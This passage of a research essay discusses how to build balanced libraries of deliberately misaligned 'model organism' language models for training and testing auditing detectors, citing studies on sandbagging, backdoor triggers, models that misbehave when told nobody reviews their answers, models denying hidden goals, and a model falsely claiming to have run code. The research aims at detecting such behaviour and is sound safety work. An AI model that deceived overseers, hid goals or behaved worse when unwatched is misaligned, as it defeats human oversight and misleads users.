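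Balancing the classes doesn't remove a correlation between class and source. To do that, researchers balance groups, each containing all the examples that share both a class and a source or other attribute. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2021) compares ways of doing this on four datasets. In one, the classifier predicts whether a person in a photograph is blond, and the training data contain 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on its worst group, averaged over the four datasets.

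| Training method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No balancing | 73.5% |
| Discard examples until the classes are equal | 69.6% |
| Sample small classes more often | 76.2% |
| Sample small groups more often | 78.4% |
| Discard examples until the groups are equal | 78.8% |
| Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss | 80.5% |

Discarding examples by class alone was worse than doing nothing. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it can remove most of a small group by chance. Similarly, a builder who cut a library down to equal numbers of harmful and harmless organisms could lose the few that break the link between category and class.

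Discarding data until all groups are the same size can work even when little data remains. In a dataset of bird photographs, the smallest of the four groups had 56 images, so equalizing the groups left 224 of the original 4,795 images. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 85.5% to 89.1%. The network had already trained on a large general collection of photographs, which makes it possible to learn from so few images.

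Balancing helped much less on a dataset of sentence pairs, where certain negative words were a clue to the right answer but appeared in few pairs. Discarding data to make the groups equal in size raised worst-group accuracy from 67.6% to 68.9%, while group DRO reached 78.0%. Idrissi and colleagues think that losing so much data to remove a mild shortcut cancelled out most of the benefit.

Group labels mattered most for choosing between trained classifiers. When Idrissi and colleagues picked training settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, even classifiers trained on equal groups lost 10.4 points. They also found that training on equal groups kept nearly all its benefit without regularisation or early stopping, while oversampling small groups lost 12 points. This fits the earlier finding that reweighting tends to lose its effect in long training runs.

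*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical explanation of why discarding data can help linear classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The boundary's position depends on extreme examples, and larger groups tend to contain more of them. When extreme values are common enough, discarding data until the groups are equal in size provably lowers the error on the worst group.

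Balancing did not solve the problem for classifiers of malicious prompts. Fomin tried weighting the classes, datasets and attack categories more evenly, and overall performance on left-out datasets stayed the same or fell by up to 1 point. Eleven of the datasets contain only one class, and weighting cannot supply examples of the missing class.

Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered overall performance by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Performance rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to identify attacks, so deleting it isn't a safe substitute for better data. The same could be true of the traces that training recipes leave in organisms.

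### Differences from organism libraries

These results can't be used to estimate the size of the effects in organism libraries. Fomin had about 105,000 prompts and Kan and colleagues had more than twice as many apps, while Shenoy and colleagues' library has 682 organisms. Leaving out one category of that library at a time would give only eight results, and some would be imprecise. For example, if a detector identified half of the 28 sandbaggers, the standard error would be about 9 percentage points, without counting variation between training runs.

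The studies also used fixed classes, such as malware or pneumonia, so they apply most directly to probes and clean-versus-poisoned classifiers. A self-report adapter could show the same fault by describing the kind of behaviour common in a category, but none of the studies tested a detector that writes descriptions.

A bigger difference is that the other fields have a population to measure. Estimates of the malware share among Android apps range from 6% to 18.8%, so researchers can build a roughly realistic test set. Nobody has a comparable estimate for misaligned models, so a builder can't match a library of model organisms to the natural class share. A tester can still measure a detector's true-positive and false-positive rates and calculate its precision for several possible shares.

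Testing on an outside source is also harder for detectors trained on model organisms. The pneumonia cases from Indiana came from real patients, but a category left out of the detector's training data still consists of models that someone trained to misbehave. A detector that fails on that category has probably learned something too narrow, but one that succeeds might still fail on a model whose bad behaviour arose by accident.

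Unlike a hospital, which has to work with the patients who arrive, a builder of a model organism library can train the harmful or harmless organisms that a category lacks.

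## How to compose an auditing library

The main rule follows from the theory of shortcuts. Apart from the behaviour itself, nothing a detector can recognise about an organism should predict whether the organism is harmful. A builder can get close to this with a crossed design, which includes organisms for every combination of the relevant factors. No one appears to have published such a library for auditing, so the case for it rests on theory, results from other classifiers and a few experiments with organisms.

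### A crossed library of 480 organisms

Suppose a builder varies the type of implanted behaviour (harmful, benign or absent), whether the behaviour is conditional, and the training recipe (four options). This gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations, or cells. With 20 organisms per cell, the library has 480 organisms, compared with Shenoy and colleagues' 682.

The table gives invented examples for one subject, medical advice. Each entry stands for four cells, one per recipe, and those four cells hold 80 organisms across all subjects.

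| | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Plays down symptoms if the user mentions a long journey to hospital | Plays down symptoms in every medical answer |
| Benign | Adds a fact about the heart if the user mentions running | Adds a fact about the heart to every medical answer |
| No behaviour | Trains on prompts with the same cues, always followed by normal answers | Trains on ordinary medical answers |

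A third of the organisms made with each recipe are harmful, as are a third of the conditional organisms and a third of the unconditional ones. A detector can't predict harm from the recipe or the presence of a trigger, so it has to learn what the behaviour does.

The builder can also cross subject with the other factors by choosing 20 subjects and including one organism per subject in every cell. Each subject then has eight harmful organisms, eight benign ones and eight with no behaviour. This design combines two alternatives that Shenoy and colleagues suggested, using many categories with few organisms in each and breaking the link between category and harm.

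Organisms on the same subject should each have a different behaviour. If one harmful behaviour filled all eight harmful cells for its subject, and one benign behaviour filled the benign cells, the library would have only 40 distinct behaviours, and a detector might memorise them. Giving each organism its own behaviour raises the total to 320, but it makes comparisons between recipes less exact, because the organisms differ in behaviour as well as recipe.

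Settings such as learning rate and adapter size have too many combinations for a library to include each one in every class. The builder can instead choose the settings at random for each organism, then check that they don't predict its class.

### Triggers followed by normal answers

The "no behaviour, conditional" cell holds models trained to answer normally even when the prompt contains a trigger. Without them, every organism trained on odd strings or special cues would have a hidden behaviour, and a detector could treat any trace of a trigger as proof of one.

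In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of models like this. One model in each pair, the organism, misbehaves when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review its answers, for example by leaving out obvious risks. The other, the control, behaves normally whatever the system prompt says. They tried ten methods of provoking the misbehaviour, each 100 times on every model, and the organisms and controls misbehaved at indistinguishable rates.

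Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on blatant examples of the behaviour, updating only a small random fraction of the weights. The model that already had the behaviour learned to show it widely before its control did. For most of the behaviours, the difference was greatest when they updated 3 to 10% of the weights. Because the controls were matched, the difference is good evidence of the hidden behaviour. In a later test on AuditBench organisms, the control was an untouched Qwen3-14B, so part of the difference could have come from fine-tuning in general.

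### Why the recipes have to vary

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small model organisms with three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They used seven training recipes, adjusted so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four interpretability tools still varied greatly between recipes in how well they revealed the same quirk.

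The training recipe that made quirks easiest to find varied across quirks, tools and base models. Mixing a quirk into the base model's original preference training often made the quirk harder to find. Distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing organism's answers, usually made quirks much harder to find than the other recipes did.

AuditBench shows a similar effect at a larger scale. In the most successful tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, a second model writes many openings, which the audited model continues as plain text. With this tool, their investigator found the behaviour in about 85% of runs on models trained on synthetic documents, but their overall figures imply a rate of about 31% for models trained on transcripts.

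Differences between training recipes matter for the class mix because a detector guesses when it can't identify an organism's trained behaviour. If the harmful organisms came from a recipe that hides behaviours well and the benign ones from one that leaves them easy to detect, the detector would learn to identify the benign behaviours but only guess at the harmful ones. Four reasonable recipes are demonstration transcripts, synthetic documents, preference training (DPO) and distillation from another organism. The clean models need the same four recipes, using ordinary transcripts, documents about an unremarkable fictional AI, ordinary preference pairs and answers from a clean model.

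The amount of ordinary data in each organism's training, meaning examples without the trained behaviour, should not depend on the organism's class. Shenoy and colleagues gave their heuristic followers no ordinary examples, their quirk organisms 500 and their backdoor organisms 1,000. For the rare quirks, 85 to 94% of the examples were ordinary. A detector might recognise these categories from the amount of ordinary data alone.

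### Checking that the labels are true

Crossing the factors achieves little if the organisms don't behave as labelled. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) measures how often an organism shows its behaviour when the trigger is present and how often it does so on matched prompts without the trigger. A conditional organism needs a high rate with the trigger and a low rate without it.

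Szablewski and colleagues built a model organism that tends to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. For each bias of this kind, they trained on 1,500 questions with the triggering feature and 500 without it, and found that the 500 helped the model learn when to show the bias. They also tested their trained organisms on unrelated prompts, where the quirk appeared in 0.14% of cases on average and never in more than 1%.

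Published organisms need the same check. Kane and colleagues used criteria fixed in advance to select AuditBench organisms by how clearly they showed their behaviour compared with the base model. They then tested organisms for seven of the 14 behaviours.

The harmful and benign organisms should also be about equally noticeable, so that the detector doesn't learn to guess one class whenever it is unsure.

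### Questions and answers

Every organism should get questions from the same pool so that the wording of a question doesn't predict the answer. Shenoy and colleagues didn't do this in their library.

For the 160 models with no behaviour, the correct answer is "nothing to report", worded in varied ways. Preference training should also reward this answer for models with no behaviour and penalise it for the others.

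This label would be the right answer for a third of the library, while each of the 320 behaviours would account for only 0.2%. A detector that can't read a model and gives its most probable answer would therefore report nothing, even if the model is harmful. Reporting nothing is better than inventing a behaviour, but it is evidence that a model is clean only if the detector reliably finds behaviours in similar organisms.

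### Testing the detector

The builder should leave whole subjects and recipes out of the detector's training and test on those, for the same reasons that Fomin left out whole datasets of malicious prompts. With 20 subjects, five training runs that each leave out a different four are enough to test every organism once. Four more runs can each leave out one recipe.

An average over all the organisms can hide a serious weakness, so results should be reported separately for each cell. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists the errors of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, separating them into four kinds of harmless input and five kinds of attack. The harmless inputs included "hard negatives", which are easily mistaken for attacks, and some kinds of input appeared only in the test data. Changes to the probe's design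 helped with long prompts, but broad generalisation also required varied training data.

Benign organisms with triggers serve as hard negatives in an auditing library. A detector that never flags an ordinary model but flags half of these triggered benign ones has probably learned to detect triggers.

Results for a single cell will be imprecise. If a detector finds half of the 20 behaviours in a cell, the standard error is 11 percentage points. It falls to about 6 points for the 80 organisms that share a class and a condition, and to 4 points for all 160 harmful organisms. A poor result in one cell is a reason to make more organisms of that kind before drawing conclusions.

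### How many clean models a false-alarm claim needs

If a detector's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n independent clean models is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean models tested, with no false alarms | Upper 95% bound on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
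| 59 | 5% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

With a single false alarm, claiming a false-alarm rate of "at most 5%" takes 93 clean models instead of 59. Models that the builder used to choose the cutoff don't count toward that number.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, the main reviewer raised no false alarms on 80 clean models from the matched sets, which puts an upper bound of 3.7% on its false-alarm rate. Gemini 4 Argon read the same summaries and flagged one of the 80, for an upper bound of 5.8%. The main reviewer did raise false alarms in the full test, where it flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%.

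The 480-organism library has 160 clean models. If the detector flags none of them, an auditor can claim a false-positive rate of at most about 2%. Each combination of recipe and condition has only 20 clean models, so the bound for any one of them is 14%. If only 2% of the audited models are harmful, even a false-positive rate of 2% means that more than half the alarms are false. An auditor who expects so few harmful models needs several hundred more clean models for testing. These are easier to make than other organisms because nobody has to invent a behaviour for them. The bound holds only for models like those tested, so the clean set should resemble the models that the auditor expects to see.

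### The training mix and the assumed mix

Splitting the training library equally among the three classes gives the detector enough examples of each, but it does not imply that a third of real models are harmful. The equal split also makes it simpler to correct for class shares, since the auditor can multiply each probability by that class's assumed share among real models and then rescale the results to sum to one.

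Suppose the detector gives a model probabilities of 0.80 for harmful, 0.15 for benign and 0.05 for no behaviour. The auditor assumes that 1% of such models are harmful, 9% have a benign quirk and 90% have neither. Multiplying each probability by the matching share gives 0.0080, 0.0135 and 0.0450, so the corrected probability of harm is 0.0080/0.0665, or 12%. With the benign share still at 9%, the corrected probability would be 41% if the harmful share were 5%, and about 1% if it were 0.1%.

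The assumed shares should come from the population under audit. A company that screens thousands of customers' models can estimate them from the detector's flags or from earlier, independently confirmed audits. An auditor with a single model has no such estimate, so they should give results for a range of shares. The report should state the shares, their source and how much worse the auditor considers a miss than a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues made a similar choice explicit when they set their probes' thresholds using a weighted error that penalises false alarms on harmless prompts most heavily.

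Nobody knows the true share of harmful models, but the auditor can still use this correction by working out the share at which the decision would change. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the model in the example is worth investigating whenever the assumed harmful share is above about 0.4%. A reader who thinks 1 in 100 such models is harmful and one who thinks 1 in 20 would therefore both investigate it.

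### Recall and cost

Correct reports fell from 40.5% to 25.6% with benign roleplay, which suggests that benign organisms may make a detector miss more harmful models. If a comparison of rankings shows that only the detector's prior has shifted, a lower cutoff would recover those models. A detector that only writes descriptions has no cutoff to lower, unless the builder also trains it on yes-or-no questions and uses the probability of "yes" as a score.

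Leaving out the benign organisms wouldn't solve the problem, because the detector would have no examples of harmless oddities. An auditor with time to investigate many false alarms might still leave them out. Most others have to weigh the loss of recall from including them against the false-alarm rate without them, which nobody has yet measured.

Cost is a more practical objection. Shenoy and colleagues list the high upfront cost of organisms, labels and adapter training as a limitation, although applying the adapter to further models is cheap. Their adapters did as well on AuditBench with 40% of the behaviours as with all of them, so a builder with less money should keep all 24 cells and put fewer organisms in each. Ten organisms per cell would make a library of 240. Dropping the awkward cells would save the same amount but bring back the shortcuts.

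### Whether realism matters more

A balanced library of unrealistic organisms could still produce a poor detector. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 organisms, each trained on data about one narrow subject. They ran each organism and its original model on random web text and averaged the differences between their activations over the first few tokens. These differences revealed that subject even though the web text was unrelated to it.

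An AI investigator that could see the differences and send five prompts identified the broad training objective for 91% of the organisms. With 50 prompts but no access to the differences, it identified the objective for 39%. Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace after broad chat training. They think narrow training overfits because a constant bias towards the subject that all the examples share can lower the model's loss.

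Crossing the factors stops these traces from predicting whether an organism is harmful, but it does not remove them. A detector could still use them to identify the behaviour, and that approach would fail on a model without them.

Two proposed remedies conflict. One, from Minder and colleagues, is to mix as much unrelated data into the training set as possible without losing the behaviour. With equal amounts of narrow and unrelated text, the investigator's average grade never rose above the grade for naming only the broad topic. In one Llama model, mixing also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to implant.

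Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to do so. In all six of their comparisons, it made the organism's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the base model's. Their organisms' activations already had almost no readable traces, so mixing in chat data had little to remove. They prefer to train with DPO rather than supervised training, and then to merge, which moves the organism's weights part of the way back towards the base model's. One adapter kept its bias when weakened to 80% of its strength, but at 60% the bias fell below their threshold.

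The disagreement probably arises because the two studies used different kinds of organism. Minder and colleagues tested mixing on models trained on synthetic documents, while Wang, Bau and Wallace trained theirs on multiple-choice answers. A builder can measure both kinds of trace and choose a remedy accordingly, but should then apply it to every class. If only the harmful organisms had chat data mixed into their training, a detector could learn to identify them by the effects of that mixing.

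Training can also damage an organism. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined published organisms that follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. On a scale where 100% means indistinguishable from the base model, the organisms scored 86% for chat quality and 47% for how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining with DPO recovered much of the loss. Damage doesn't always make a behaviour easier to find. In a second published set of 19 organisms, a simple readout of the activations revealed more about the quirk in organisms that had kept more of the base model's knowledge. These are correlations, and in the medical organisms, whether they were positive or negative depended on the bias.

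Other organisms lose their trained behavior easily. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that earlier models trained to withhold answers often revealed them after a few turns of prompting or some unrelated training. They argue that a model organism of this kind should withhold answers only where its overseer would also fail, keep withholding them under pressure, and still know them. The last condition also matters for labeling, since a model that has lost an ability isn't hiding it. Their strongest organism was much more robust than earlier ones and met the other two conditions, though it only partly resisted further training.

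The evidence that training recipes affect what auditing tools can find is stronger than the evidence on the share of benign organisms, which comes from single training runs. A builder who must choose should therefore vary the recipes first. The library still needs a balanced mix, however realistic its organisms are, because a detector could learn to equate triggers with harm if every organism with a trigger were harmful.

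Some of the testing should use behaviours that nobody implanted, because a detector that also finds these has learned something beyond the traces of deliberate implanting. Kane and colleagues used two such behaviours. Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claims to have run code that it can't run. When they updated only 5% of the adapter weights, Qwen reached 64% of its full-training score for false claims about code, but 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in it.

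### Probes trained without organisms

A builder can avoid the class mix of an organism library by training on other data. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on transcripts in which the model's last answer either contradicts or agrees with something established earlier. The transcript shows whether the answer is false, so nobody has to implant a behaviour to know the label. They balanced the two labels, controlled for transcript length and number of messages, and limited each of 28 transcript families to 8,000 examples.

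The model organisms were used only for testing. Eight models with hidden goals denied having a particular goal, which was sometimes their own and sometimes not. A probe had to tell the false denials from the true ones.

| Organism | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five of the eight | 90.4 to 99.7% |
| Two with goals related to gender | 81% and 83% |
| One that underperforms in maths | 63% |

For the maths organism, the AUC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such an example, the model may not believe it has the goal. A simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny having lied, had about the same median AUC as the probe (91.3% versus 90.8%).

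One of the organisms steers customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, only if the system prompt says that they are enterprise users. With that prompt, the probe caught 94% of false denials of this goal at a false-positive rate of 2%. When the prompt described a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of denials. The probe may be right about what the model believes at that moment, but an auditor who tested only with the free-user prompt would miss the behaviour.

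These probes can't replace a detector that names unknown behaviours, because the auditor has to ask about the right goal. The 2% cutoffs also came from each organism's honest denials, which an auditor could not label in an unfamiliar model. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. The probes are still a useful check on a detector trained on a library, because the two have different training data and so are less likely to share a bias. The families of transcripts need the same care as behaviour categories, because a family with mostly false answers would create another shortcut.

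### The missing experiment

The most useful next experiment would vary only the benign share of the library and measure the effect on a detector. Each library could have 200 organisms, 40 of them clean. The benign share of the other 160 would be 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the library.

The builder would make two versions of each library. In the separate version, harmful organisms use two of the four recipes and benign organisms use the other two. In the crossed version, both classes use all four. Clean models use all four in both versions. Because harmful organisms use fewer recipes in the separate version, the two versions would differ even at a benign share of 0%. The fair comparison is therefore how each changes as that share rises.

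Five training runs for each of the ten libraries would total 50. If results from repeated runs had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of 4.4 points. That is precise enough to confirm or rule out a gap as large as 15 points.

If the library size is fixed, adding benign organisms means including fewer harmful ones. Five more runs on a crossed library with 80 harmful organisms, 40 clean models and no benign organisms would show how much of any change comes from having fewer harmful examples.

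The tester would run every detector on the same 80 harmful organisms, 80 benign organisms and 300 clean models. The test set would use subjects absent from training and include every recipe in each class. The tester would record recall, false alarms on benign and clean models separately, and AUC, calculated from the detector's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the model has a harmful hidden behaviour. The likely explanations predict different results on these measures.

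| Explanation | Expected result as the benign share rises |
|---|---|
| Shifted prior | Recall and false alarms both fall, while AUC stays about the same |
| Recipe shortcut | AUC falls in the separate version but not in the crossed one |
| Too few harmful organisms | AUC falls in both versions, and also in the small library with no benign organisms |

Adding AuditBench to the tests would connect the results to the earlier fall in correct reports. The base model should probably be Llama 70B, despite the cost, because adapters for Qwen3-14B identified so few AuditBench behaviours that a change would be hard to see. The same plan would work for conditional behaviours. The builder would raise the conditional share in steps, and the tester would count how often the detector reports a trigger for a behaviour that is always present.
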